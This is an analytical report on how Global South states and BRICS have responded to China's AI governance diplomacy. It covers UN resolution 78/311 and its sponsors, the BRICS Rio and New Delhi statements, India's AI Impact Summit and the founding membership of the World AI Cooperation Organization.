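# How the Global South and BRICS have responded to China's AI governance diplomacy

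## China's proposals and the 2024 UN resolution on AI capacity-building

AI governance covers the laws, standards and institutions that governments use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Since 2023, China has presented a series of AI governance proposals to the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. China counts itself as one of these countries.

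China's proposals start from the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles that President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. Its central principle is that all countries, whatever their size or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. Under the initiative, suppliers of AI should respect the sovereignty of the countries they serve and follow local law, and no state should use AI to interfere in another's internal affairs. AI should also be "people-centred" and "for good", meaning that it should serve human welfare everywhere. In the text, China rejects exclusive blocs and technological monopolies, and favours talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. Chinese diplomats have since repeated these points. In May 2025, the state newspaper China Daily quoted Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, on the right of developing countries to use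 AI "on an equal footing".

Poorer states have reason to consider China's proposals. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of a UN advisory body, found that seven countries are party to all of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while 118 are party to none. The gap in resources, usually called the AI divide, is also wide. In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the Secretary-General reported that 59 per cent of member states, and 84 per cent of the least developed countries, had no national AI strategy in 2024. A government in that position loses little by endorsing equal rights, and it may gain training, computing power or a say in AI governance.

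China's later proposals were a UN resolution (July 2024), a capacity-building action plan (September 2024), a diplomatic group at the UN (December 2024), a Global AI Governance Action Plan (July 2025) and the World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, in Shanghai (July 2026).

### What resolution 78/311 asks for

UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is the only item in this series that the whole UN membership has adopted. It concerns capacity-building, which means helping a country gain the skills, infrastructure, data and institutions to develop, use and regulate AI. The resolution is five pages long, and most of its fifteen numbered paragraphs open with a soft verb such as "encourages" or "calls upon". General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations that do not bind states, and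 the preamble limits this one to the non-military domain.

Paragraph 5 contains most of the resolution's practical content. In it, the Assembly encourages developed countries and "those developing countries in a position to do so" to share knowledge, train personnel, give technical assistance, and set up voluntary joint laboratories and AI capacity-building centres. China describes itself as a developing country, which would place it in the second group.

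Paragraph 2 encourages the international community to increase financing and technical assistance, but it sets no amount or deadline and names no donors. Technology transfer is "on mutually agreed terms", a long-standing compromise in UN texts, which means that the owner of a technology has to consent to passing it on and can set the price. The preamble adds respect for intellectual property rights. The text gives countries no claim to foreign chips or models.

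Paragraph 6 is more pointed, calling for "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" across the life cycle of AI systems. It names no country and doesn't define the phrase, but its timing suggests a link to US policy. On 21 June 2024, four days before China's draft appeared, the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that Fu attacked the rule when he spoke about the resolution's adoption. China could therefore read paragraph 6 as a rebuke to Washington. The United States could still sponsor the resolution because it would be unlikely to accept that its security controls are discriminatory.

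The resolution's last and most concrete instruction, in paragraph 15, is for the Secretary-General to report to the Assembly at its eightieth session (September 2025 to September 2026) on the particular challenges that developing countries face in building AI capacity, with recommendations.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 1 July 2024. No state called for a vote, but some of the 193 members may have been unenthusiastic, and there is no tally of yes votes and abstentions to show the degree of support.

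### Chinese and American wording

Three months earlier, the Assembly had adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, the US-led resolution 78/265. Comparing the two texts shows how much of China's Initiative remained after the negotiation.

Several phrases in 78/311 closely match the Initiative. The preamble contains the principle of "artificial intelligence for good for all" and a "people-centred" vision, and it holds that member states should enjoy "equal opportunities" in the design, development and use of AI, which is weaker than the Initiative's call for equal rights. The UN's role is also reduced. In paragraph 12, the Assembly supports a central and coordinating role for the UN in "international development cooperation", which is much narrower than a central role in governing AI. The resolution does not use the word "sovereignty". The closest it comes is referring to international law,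 the UN Charter and each country's "national needs, policies and priorities".

Even the phrases that sound Chinese come from older UN language. The World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference, used "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented" to describe its vision in 2003. "AI for Good" is a platform run by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and the American drafters cited it in their own text.

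Other passages come straight from the US-led resolution. The draft of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines such systems as "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive" and fully respectful of human rights and international law. China's text repeats that definition almost word for word but omits the ending, "privacy preserving, sustainable development oriented, and responsible". The borrowing extends to the development language. Both resolutions open their operative part with the commitment to bridge AI divides "between and within countries", and the American draft already included technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms".

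China left several provisions of 78/265 out of 78/311. In 78/265, the Assembly calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. It also encourages testing before deployment, incident reporting, and labels or watermarks for AI-generated content. The later resolution mentions human rights in the preamble and two operative paragraphs, but makes no comparable demand.

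China probably won American support partly by accepting American vocabulary, but the concession was smaller than that suggests. UN diplomats habitually reuse language that members have already accepted because they don't have to negotiate it again, and China had itself co-sponsored the American resolution, 78/265, in March. China gained a resolution devoted entirely to capacity-building, which had been only one of many themes in the American text. Fu drew much the same distinction after the adoption, ABC News reported, calling the earlier measure "more general" and saying the new one concentrated on capacity-building.

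### Who sponsored it

A co-sponsor is a member state that adds its name to a draft resolution before or at its adoption. China and 27 other states tabled the draft on 25 June 2024. Another 115 had added their names by the time it was adopted, for a total of 143 in the UN General Assembly's record, counting two duplicated names only once. The Assembly's record for the American text, counted the same way, lists 123. The comparison below uses the current membership of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and of BRICS, whose eleven members include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

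| Sponsors | China's text (78/311) | US-led text (78/265) |
|---|---|---|
| States that tabled the draft | 28 | 55 |
| All sponsors | 143 | 123 |
| Sponsors of this text only | 39 | 19 |
| African states, of 54 | 39 | 22 |
| BRICS members, of 11 | 10 | 9 |
| ASEAN members, of 11 | 10 | 7 |
| G7 members, of 7 | 7 | 7 |

The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Australia and every European Union member except Lithuania sponsored China's text, but none of them was among the 28 countries that tabled it. Half of those 28 were African, and the others included Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Cuba, Iran and Venezuela.

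India is the only BRICS member that did not sponsor China's resolution, and the Philippines is the only ASEAN member. Both sponsored the American one, while Russia and Iran sponsored only China's. The sponsor list does not include reasons, and neither India nor the Philippines forced a vote on China's resolution, so their absence falls well short of opposition. But India's absence matters more than most because it is the largest developing country after China and has ambitions to speak for the Global South.

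The overlap is larger than any of these differences. 104 states sponsored both texts, including China and the United States, which each sponsored the other's. Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were among the states that tabled both drafts. Zambia later became China's co-chair in the diplomatic group that followed the resolution. Because it had backed the US text early on, its partnership with China can't have started from a refusal to partner with the United States.

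The states that sponsored only one of the two resolutions offer some evidence of political alignment. The 39 that sponsored only the Chinese text include Russia, Belarus, Syria, Cuba and Nicaragua, which often oppose Washington at the UN. But 19 of the 39 are African, among them Ghana, Rwanda, Uganda and Angola, and an anti-American motive poorly explains the choice of most of these. The Chinese resolution, which dealt only with training, finance and infrastructure, was closer to their needs than the American one, which also covered watermarks and risk assessments. Of the 19 states that sponsored only the American text, five (Guatemala, Haiti, the Marshall Islands, Palau and Paraguay) had diplomatic relations with Taiwan rather than with Beijing, which readily explains their choice and makes it little evidence of their views on AI.

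Sponsoring the resolution committed a government to no payment or legal duty and left it free to sign something else the next month. It also carried no diplomatic risk, because the United States and European countries were sponsors too. The 143 sponsors are good evidence that a large majority of states agree with the text, which Washington could also accept, but no evidence that those states prefer Chinese rules or technology. Nor does their sponsorship show that they endorse the Initiative's sovereignty principles, which the resolution doesn't contain.

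The exercise was still significant. China's resolution had 39 African sponsors and the earlier one had 22, a gap too large to explain as routine courtesy, even though the second text benefited from the first one's consensus. China also showed that it could draft a resolution on AI and win the support of the whole Assembly. The resolution had two verifiable follow-ups, a diplomatic group and the report requested in paragraph 15.

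### The Group of Friends

A "group of friends" at the UN is an informal circle of member states that meets on one subject. China began preparing for this one in September 2024, when it and Zambia organized a high-level meeting on AI capacity-building in New York. At the meeting, China presented its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, a list of goals and Chinese offers on digital infrastructure, industrial uses of AI, training, data and safety. In a message to the meeting, UN Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed promoted the UN's own plans for a network of AI centres, a global fund and a common framework for data.

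China and Zambia chaired the first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building on 3 December 2024. Fu spoke for China. Prudence Kaoma, acting permanent secretary of Zambia's Ministry of Finance and National Planning, spoke for Zambia, according to Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends*. Representatives of more than 80 other countries attended. China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* lists Brazil, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia among them, as well as the United States, France and the United Kingdom.

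American attendance shows why such figures should not be read as membership counts. A government can send a diplomat to hear what China is offering, or to report on who else has come, without joining anything. None of the Chinese or UN accounts of these meetings includes a list of members, so the figure of "more than 80" reflects attendance and does not establish the size of the group.

The next public event, "From Divide to Synergy", was held on 6 May 2025 alongside a UN forum on science and technology. More than 70 countries attended, according to the China Association for Science and Technology's *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025). The association, a state-backed body for Chinese scientists, was one of the hosts. The discussion focused on frameworks for cooperation, and Fu repeated China's support for equal rights and for the UN.

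A year later, the topic had narrowed to engineering. UN Web TV's *AI Empowering Engineering Capacity-Building* describes the meeting of 5 May 2026 as a presentation of case studies and practical applications. Chinese academicians and the head of an AI school in Shanghai spoke about engineering, deep-space computing and disaster prevention. Zambia's ambassador, Chola Milambo, insisted that AI should serve the development priorities of the Global South. The China Association for Science and Technology's *Special Meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2026) puts attendance at over 120 people from more than 50 countries and international organizations. That figure combines states and organizations, so the number of states may have been lower. The association, which helped organize the event, adds that national representatives praised the group, but it doesn't name them.

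By these figures, attendance has fallen at each of the three meetings. A launch draws more diplomats than a technical session, and the organizers' counts are rough, so the decline need not mean disillusionment. But it fits poorly with Fu's claim in his speech that day that the group had "grown from strength to strength".

The same speech gives the fullest account of the group's activities. Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, counted four open meetings and three workshops in China, attended by nearly 200 representatives of member states. He announced another workshop for African and Asia-Pacific countries, to be held with the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs in Zhejiang province, China, at the end of May. Fu spoke of two years of work, but the group had first met only seventeen months earlier, so his total may include activities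 from before it existed. A September 2024 workshop in Shanghai may well be one of these. Global Issues' *Make AI work for everyone, UN chief says* (2024) reported UN Secretary-General António Guterres's video message to that workshop.

Nearly 200 participants is about one official for each UN member state. That is a respectable record for an informal group, and participants will have made useful contacts, but it is very small compared with the needs the resolution describes. Fu gave no figures for computing power supplied, money spent or national strategies written with the group's help, and did not say how participants used their training once they were home. Most of the practical offers come from larger training and funding programmes that China and Western governments run outside the group.

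### The Secretary-General's report and the missing money

*News and Resources*, the publications list of the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, shows no report by the Secretary-General under resolution 78/311. He may still have delivered one as part of another document, since paragraph 15 called for a report "within existing resources, processes and documents". The undated headline at the top of the list is about his call for a global fund to close AI capacity gaps in developing countries, and it may refer to the missing report. The United Nations' *Science, technology and innovation for sustainable development* (2025), the obvious candidate from the eightieth session, responds to a different resolution, 78/160.

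The July 2025 report on financing AI capacity-building covers much of the same ground, but UN members requested it separately, in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted in September 2024. In the report, the Secretary-General sorts countries into five tiers. Those in tier 0, "AI nascent", have unreliable electricity and connectivity, few data sets and hardly any experts, while those in tier 4 train their own large models. Countries in the bottom tiers find it extremely hard to get private loans or investment because the returns are too low for the risk, so they depend on their own budgets, aid and philanthropy.

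He found the supply of aid patchy. Governments and companies had announced large sums, in several cases without saying where the money would come from, and many of the funds were national or regional. The biggest announcement for developing countries was a planned $60 billion fund for Africa. Even if it reached all 54 African states, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing from the recent announcements. The United Nations report also warns that funds may compete with one another and duplicate work. Each new Chinese or Western scheme adds to that risk.

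His main proposal is a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, it would help a group of tier 0 countries reach tier 1, which means having a national strategy, basic computing power and a few working applications in fields such as health or farming. Governments and philanthropies would contribute voluntarily, and large technology platforms might donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Recipients and donors would both sit on the steering committee, and independent panels would assess proposals. He suggests tying payments to results, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does.

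For a poor country, the fund would differ a good deal from a place at a workshop in China, where the host chooses the programme and the guests. It would also depend on rich states contributing to it without controlling it, and neither China nor the United States had to promise such contributions when it sponsored resolution 78/311. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN capacity-building network by the time Guterres spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. His proposals for the fund were still to come.

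## The BRICS leaders' statement of 2025 and its follow-up under India

BRICS is much smaller than the General Assembly, but in some ways it is a harder forum for China. Several of its eleven members have their own AI ambitions. The chair, which rotates every year, steers the drafting, and every member has to agree to the result. Brazil chaired BRICS in 2025 and made AI governance one of its priorities. The outcome was the *Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, or Rio statement, which the BRICS leaders adopted at their summit in Rio de Janeiro on 6 and 7 July. Xi did not attend and sent his premier, Li Qiang.

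Sun, in *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance*, a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, calls the 2025 statement the first consensus document on AI governance from BRICS leaders. Maiva D'Auria, writing for the Brazilian chairmanship, counts more than 200 meetings in preparation for the summit. These covered every subject from hunger to climate, so the total gives little idea of how hard the members bargained over AI. The leaders gave the AI statement a prominent place in their main summit declaration, underlining its significance in the fourth paragraph alongside that of a text on climate finance (BRICS, 2025).

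### What the leaders agreed

The Rio statement is a set of guidelines that begins by placing the United Nations at the core of AI governance. The leaders say countries must avoid fragmented and duplicate governance efforts "at all costs", a warning that fits badly with China's founding of WAICO a year later. They promise to help set up only two bodies, both under the UN: the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, and an independent scientific panel.

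Under the heading of digital sovereignty, the BRICS leaders support every country's right to write its own AI rules, develop its own technology and protect its data. They say countries should do so "while upholding fundamental rights", but they do not list those rights or say who would judge a breach.

In the passage on access, the leaders state that all countries have the right to "benefit from, develop, and use AI". They call for cooperation to ease access to AI technology and "critical components", which in practice must mainly mean advanced chips. They do not mention chips or the American export controls that restrict their sale. This omission suits India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which want American chips and have to negotiate with Washington for them.

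The leaders also encourage open-source development, in which developers publish software or models for others to run, inspect and change. They favour open, specialized and resource-efficient models. A country with little computing power can do more with a small model it can adapt than with a large one it can only rent. But they encourage open-source development "in line with national policies and priorities", so each government can still keep its best models closed. The leaders want UN agencies and the public sector to work on technical standards alongside standards organizations, and they warn against standards that shut smaller companies and developing economies out of the market.

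The statement is more demanding on data and copyright. The leaders say developing countries should have fair and secure access to good data, subject to privacy law, intellectual property and national security. They call for protection against unauthorized use of copyrighted work by AI, to prevent "exploitative data extraction" and allow "fair remuneration mechanisms". They also want transparency about models' inputs and outputs. China has many AI developers that would have to pay and disclose under such rules, as well as authors and artists who would benefit.

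Other guidelines deal with AI's effects on people. The leaders call it imperative to safeguard workers' rights as digital platforms and generative AI change the job market. They want independent audits for bias and "ultimate authority and oversight from humans". They worry that students and others who rely too much on AI may become worse at thinking for themselves.

Near the end of the statement, the leaders give a guideline on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual tasks. In its heading they urge "a prudent approach", but they warn mainly of economic harm, saying that if a few actors control AGI, inequality could grow and poorer countries could become dependent on those actors. They do not discuss the possibility that people might lose control of AGI, and they propose no tests, capability thresholds or limits on research.

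The leaders' statement applies only to non-military AI. It sets no budget or deadline, creates no institution and leaves members to apply its guidelines through national or international frameworks. Supporting it therefore commits a country to about as little as supporting a General Assembly resolution. But a BRICS member can't quietly leave its name off a BRICS text, as India could with the sponsor list for resolution 78/311. In Rio, India agreed to much the same language on capacity-building, which suggests that its absence from that list had little to do with the resolution's content.

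### How Chinese is the text?

The table sets the Rio statement beside China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023.

| Subject | China's Initiative | Rio statement |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Suppliers of AI respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they serve | Each country writes its own rules and develops its own technology |
| Access | Equal rights to develop and use AI | The right of all countries to benefit from, develop and use AI |
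| Open source | AI technology available to the public on open-source terms | Open-source development, in line with national policies |
| Trade | Opposition to technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures | Cooperation to avoid barriers to AI supply chains |
| Institutions | UN talks on a new international institution | UN forums that member states had already agreed to create |
| Disinformation | Opposition to using AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in other states | Media education, digital literacy and tools to flag false content |
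| Copyright and work | No provisions | Fair remuneration for rights holders, protection for workers |

The leaders' statement overlaps with China's Initiative on sovereignty, access, open source and capacity-building for developing countries. This is weak evidence of Chinese authorship, because Brazil, India and Russia have all defended digital sovereignty for years in their own interest. The leaders never name the Initiative. The ethical framework they cite is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which UNESCO's members, including China, adopted in 2021.

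Where the two texts differ, the Rio statement is often closer to Brazil's agenda. In December 2024 the Brazilian Senate had passed an AI bill that would make developers pay for the copyrighted works they use. Brazil had also made "information integrity", the fight against false and manipulated content, a priority when it chaired the G20 that year. It was about to host the UN climate conference of November 2025, which may help to explain the statement's long guideline on the emissions, water use and electronic waste of AI systems. These parallels suggest that Brazilian diplomats wrote those passages, but don't prove it.

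Information integrity is the least clear of these cases. China also campaigns against AI-made disinformation, and a Chinese drafter could easily have written the leaders' warning about "incitement of social unrest". The Brazilian influence is easier to see in the remedies, such as media education and local communication work.

Commentators on BRICS cooperation in AI tend to emphasise their own themes. Sun calls the statement a landmark and lists its principles, but doesn't credit them to China. The closest the article comes to doing so is the photograph above it, which shows the logo of a Chinese AI centre for BRICS countries. In *Opportunities and Challenges of BRICS Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence*, Jiang (2026), a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai writing for a Brazilian think tank, stresses innovation, competitiveness and industrial upgrading. In *BRICS' AI Cooperation*,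 the South African commentator Mdlokovana (2025) sees reducing reliance on Western technology as the goal and the 2024 summit in Kazan, Russia, as the pivotal moment. D'Auria presents the Rio summit as a defence of multilateralism and international law.

The Rio statement is best understood as a Brazilian-led compromise that China could easily accept. BRICS leaders backed several of China's principles, but in a form that no member has to regard as Chinese.

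### The China-BRICS centre in Shanghai

The China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center, shown in the photograph, opened at a city conference in Shanghai. The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality (2025) reported the opening in January 2025, along with the city's plans for AI models and cheaper computing. The centre's profile on a UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) site, *China-BRICS AI Development & Cooperation Centre*, promises knowledge exchange, joint research and capacity-building for "our member countries". It lists as deputy director Wei Liang, who is also a vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry.

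The centre's best-documented work has concerned companies. In July 2025 it launched an enterprise committee at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025) describes a guidance framework for AI firms expanding abroad as the first key outcome. The CAREC Institute, a research body for Central Asian economic cooperation, took part in the launch of an international AI industry network at the same forum. Fudan University reports that a year later, students from a BRICS summer school toured the centre's exhibition hall and tried a Chinese video generator, Tencent's palm-payment system, smart glasses and a robotic exoskeleton.

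All this looks more like trade promotion than joint research. It could still help other BRICS countries, whose companies may want Chinese products and partners, but Chinese exporters probably benefit most.

Officials have also been able to train at an older BRICS innovation centre in the Chinese port of Xiamen. Asia News Network's *AI offers fresh potential for BRICS cooperation* (2024) reports that Dipuo Mazibuko, a South African official, spent 20 days on the centre's course in AI technology and governance. Xiamen also hosts an annual industrial forum, where participants signed 14 projects in September 2025 (Zhu, 2025, *BRICS Forum in Xiamen Seals 14 Industry Deals*).

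### India's AI Impact Summit

India took the BRICS chair for 2026. It had already chaired a meeting of BRICS ministers in September 2025, and their media statement reaffirmed their commitment to implementing the Rio statement (BRICS, 2025). But India made its most ambitious move on AI outside BRICS, when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit was the fourth in a series of intergovernmental AI summits that Britain began in 2023. Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) describes it as India's attempt to propose a path between Washington and Beijing.

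Participants organized their declaration around seven themes, which India called chakras (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The themes include skills, AI in science, energy efficiency and "democratizing AI resources", which means making computing power, data and models cheaper and easier to obtain. Accompanying projects include a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a shared collection of successful AI applications, a library of safety tools and a network of scientific institutions. Participants mostly "take note" of these projects, which in diplomatic language stops short of endorsing them. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* also stresses that the principles are voluntary.

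By the close of the summit, 88 countries and organizations had endorsed the declaration, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The ministry's list has since grown to 92 names: 90 states, the European Union and a UN fund for agriculture. China and the United States are both on it. That was an achievement for India, because the United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign the declaration of the previous summit, in Paris. Of the eleven BRICS members, only South Africa did not endorse India's text, and the list includes no explanation.

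The declaration does not mention the United Nations, human rights or developing countries, all of which appear in the Rio statement. These omissions probably made it easier for the American government, which opposes international control of AI, to add its name, but they also make the text a rather thin expression of Southern demands.

The list of endorsers raises a similar doubt about India's bid to speak for the Global South. Only 12 of the 54 African states are on it, whereas 39 sponsored China's UN resolution. Zambia, which chairs the Group of Friends with China, is not on it. The comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage, since sponsoring a resolution in New York, where nearly every state has a mission, takes less effort than joining a summit in Delhi. Still, India won over the rich countries more completely than the poor ones. China's endorsement shows that it was willing to support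 a rival's summit, and doing so did not hinder its own plans.

### The New Delhi Declaration

The war in Iran made BRICS politics much harder in 2026. In May the foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement, so India issued the *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026) instead. The disagreement was not over AI. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* reports that the ministers called for international cooperation to make AI resources more accessible. Their leaders used similar wording four months later.

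The leaders met in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026. Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026) reports that they adopted their declaration by consensus after negotiations over differences between Iran and the United Arab Emirates. According to the fullest account of what they agreed on AI, Webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026), the leaders committed to implementing the Rio statement, congratulated India on its AI summit, and acknowledged the World AI Conference in Shanghai and its contribution to cooperation on "AI for good and for all".

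BRICS members promise to carry out the text they negotiated, praise India's summit and merely acknowledge China's conference. Some of this is courtesy to India as chair, but India also influenced the substance. The leaders call for access to AI resources, trustworthy AI, AI science, energy efficiency, and AI for "economic growth and social good", which cover five of the seven themes of India's summit. China's phrase "for good and for all" appears in the sentence about China's own event.

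The BRICS leaders kept copyright on their agenda after India took over the chair from Brazil. According to Webindia123, they again called for fair remuneration for rights holders, this time with respect for the needs of developing countries, and repeated the concern they raised in Rio about the misuse of cultural heritage in AI training data. Copyright may have begun as a Brazilian priority, but other members have since had a chance to drop it and have not. The commitment to implement the Rio statement still has no timetable or body to check progress, so it adds political weight but little pressure to act.

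Xi used the summit to ask for more. He offered five proposals, which Raj (2026), in *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push*, sets out. The first was a BRICS open-source AI community, with cooperation on large language models and training programmes. The others concerned special economic zones, a cloud platform, smart factories and engineers. Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026) translates the first idea as a "zone". Xi also invited BRICS members to join WAICO, according to a digest of a Japan Times report, BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S.*

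The digest adds that the leaders' declaration did not explicitly endorse Xi's AI proposals. This is less significant for the open-source community, because the leaders adopted the declaration on Saturday and Xi presented his proposals on Sunday. Neither the digest nor Webindia123 reports that the leaders welcomed WAICO by name. That apparent omission is more significant, because WAICO was already two months old and they could have included it.

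*Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) notes that China made its open-source offer while considering restrictions on its own models. If it imposes them, countries that built their services on Chinese models could be unable to use the newest ones. India has further reasons for caution. Chinese analysts in *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (Deng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, see common interests in AI applications and infrastructure but say that the two countries need more political trust. China will have another chance to win formal support for its proposals when it hosts the BRICS summit in 2027.

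## Who joined the World AI Cooperation Organization and who stayed out

Joining WAICO is a bigger commitment than backing a UN resolution or a BRICS statement, because a government has to sign an international agreement and become a member of a permanent organization headquartered in Shanghai. In November 2026 China counted 38 founding members, about a quarter of the number of governments that had sponsored its UN resolution, 78/311.

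### From proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presents the proposal as part of China's efforts to make AI development and governance more open and equitable.

China then announced no members for almost a year. Xi promoted the plan to Asian and Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in South Korea in November 2025. In June 2026, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), China was still preparing the organization and inviting all parties to take part.

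The signing took place on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's World AI Conference opened. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports 29 signatories, including China. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Many other governments came to Shanghai that week but did not sign. The ministry counted around 80 countries and international organizations at the conference's high-level meeting on AI governance.

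Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while Iran, Sudan and Vietnam used diplomats already posted to China. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) adds Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, which also used diplomats posted there. Two weeks is little time to change a government's mind, so most of the eight had probably decided earlier and were waiting for approval at home.

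Recruitment then almost stopped. On 9 November, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the organization had 38 members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report by 曹 and 孙 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua. Only one country had joined in more than three months, during which Xi personally invited the BRICS countries to join. Guo did not name the new member.

He was speaking because China had just ratified the agreement. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, voted for it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The full text of the decision, in 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence and contains no reservations.

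Guo said China ratified before any of the other 37 countries. Russia followed on 18 November. *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Казаков, 2026), a report for the Russian news site Vesti, says Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed an order accepting the agreement and told the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government.

A state that has signed a treaty consents to be bound by it through ratification or acceptance, which are much the same act. China and Russia both took this second step, which suggests that the July signatures were not enough by themselves to bind the signatories. Until a signatory ratifies or accepts the treaty, international law normally requires only that it not undermine the treaty's purpose. China's figure of 38 founding members is therefore best read as a count of signatures, some of which may take years to become full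 commitments.

The organization was also unfinished. In November, Guo was still talking about preparing it and turning it into a working body. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, had offered in July to host its first meeting in Astana, according to *Токаев предложил провести в Астане первое заседание Всемирной организации по ИИ* in the Kazakh weekly Ак Жайык.

### What members accept

The Foreign Ministry describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and a "people-centered" principle. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standardization for European standards bodies, summarizes the founding agreement more fully in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. By its account, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and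 subsidiary bodies, and it can admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organization as an observer. A cautious government could therefore follow the work as an observer without signing the agreement.

WAICO has three priorities. The first is building capacity through training, joint research, technical cooperation and policy exchanges. The second is matching supply with demand, so that a country looking for an AI system for farming or health, for example, could find a supplier. The third is supporting the UN, in particular by carrying out the Global Digital Compact.

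The second priority, matching supply with demand, probably matters most to Chinese companies. China is by far the strongest AI developer in the organization, and SESEC notes that most other members have limited technological capabilities. The matching will therefore mostly mean introducing Chinese suppliers to foreign customers. Those customers may well benefit, especially if they get open models they can adapt, but they will have few other suppliers to compare within the organization.

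SESEC mentions no rule on how members must regulate, test or label AI. The shorter accounts of the agreement's aims are similar. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, and Парламентская газета's *Кабмин одобрил подписание соглашения о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian parliament's newspaper, both list better access to AI and the promotion of safe, ethical and trustworthy systems. A member could share these aims for the organization without changing its own AI laws.

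China's power over WAICO will depend on how the Council votes, who pays for the Secretariat and how easily a member can leave. SESEC's summary covers none of these. Hosting the headquarters gives China an advantage in any case, since the host of a small organization usually supplies much of its staff and money.

Joining WAICO is nevertheless a stronger endorsement of Chinese ideas than sponsoring resolution 78/311 was. WAICO's principles include "civilizational diversity" and respect for national sovereignty, while the resolution does not contain the word "sovereignty". In Shanghai, China did not have to make the text acceptable to the United States and Europe. The text still repeats some phrases from the resolution, including the call for a fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI and the originally American language about safe, secure and trustworthy systems.

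SESEC also raises the possibility that members will end up adopting Chinese-led standards in practice, and compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. This could happen without a vote. If a ministry trains its staff on Chinese models and then buys Chinese equipment, Chinese technical standards come with the purchase, and switching later is expensive. The worry is reasonable, but WAICO has barely started work, so it is too early to tell whether this will happen.

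### The membership in numbers

SESEC lists the 37 countries that had signed by the end of July: 16 in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The table lists them beside the sponsors of resolution 78/311. The 38th member has not yet been named and may add one to a regional count.

| | Sponsors of resolution 78/311 | WAICO signatories, July 2026 |
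|---|---|---|
| All states | 143 | 37 |
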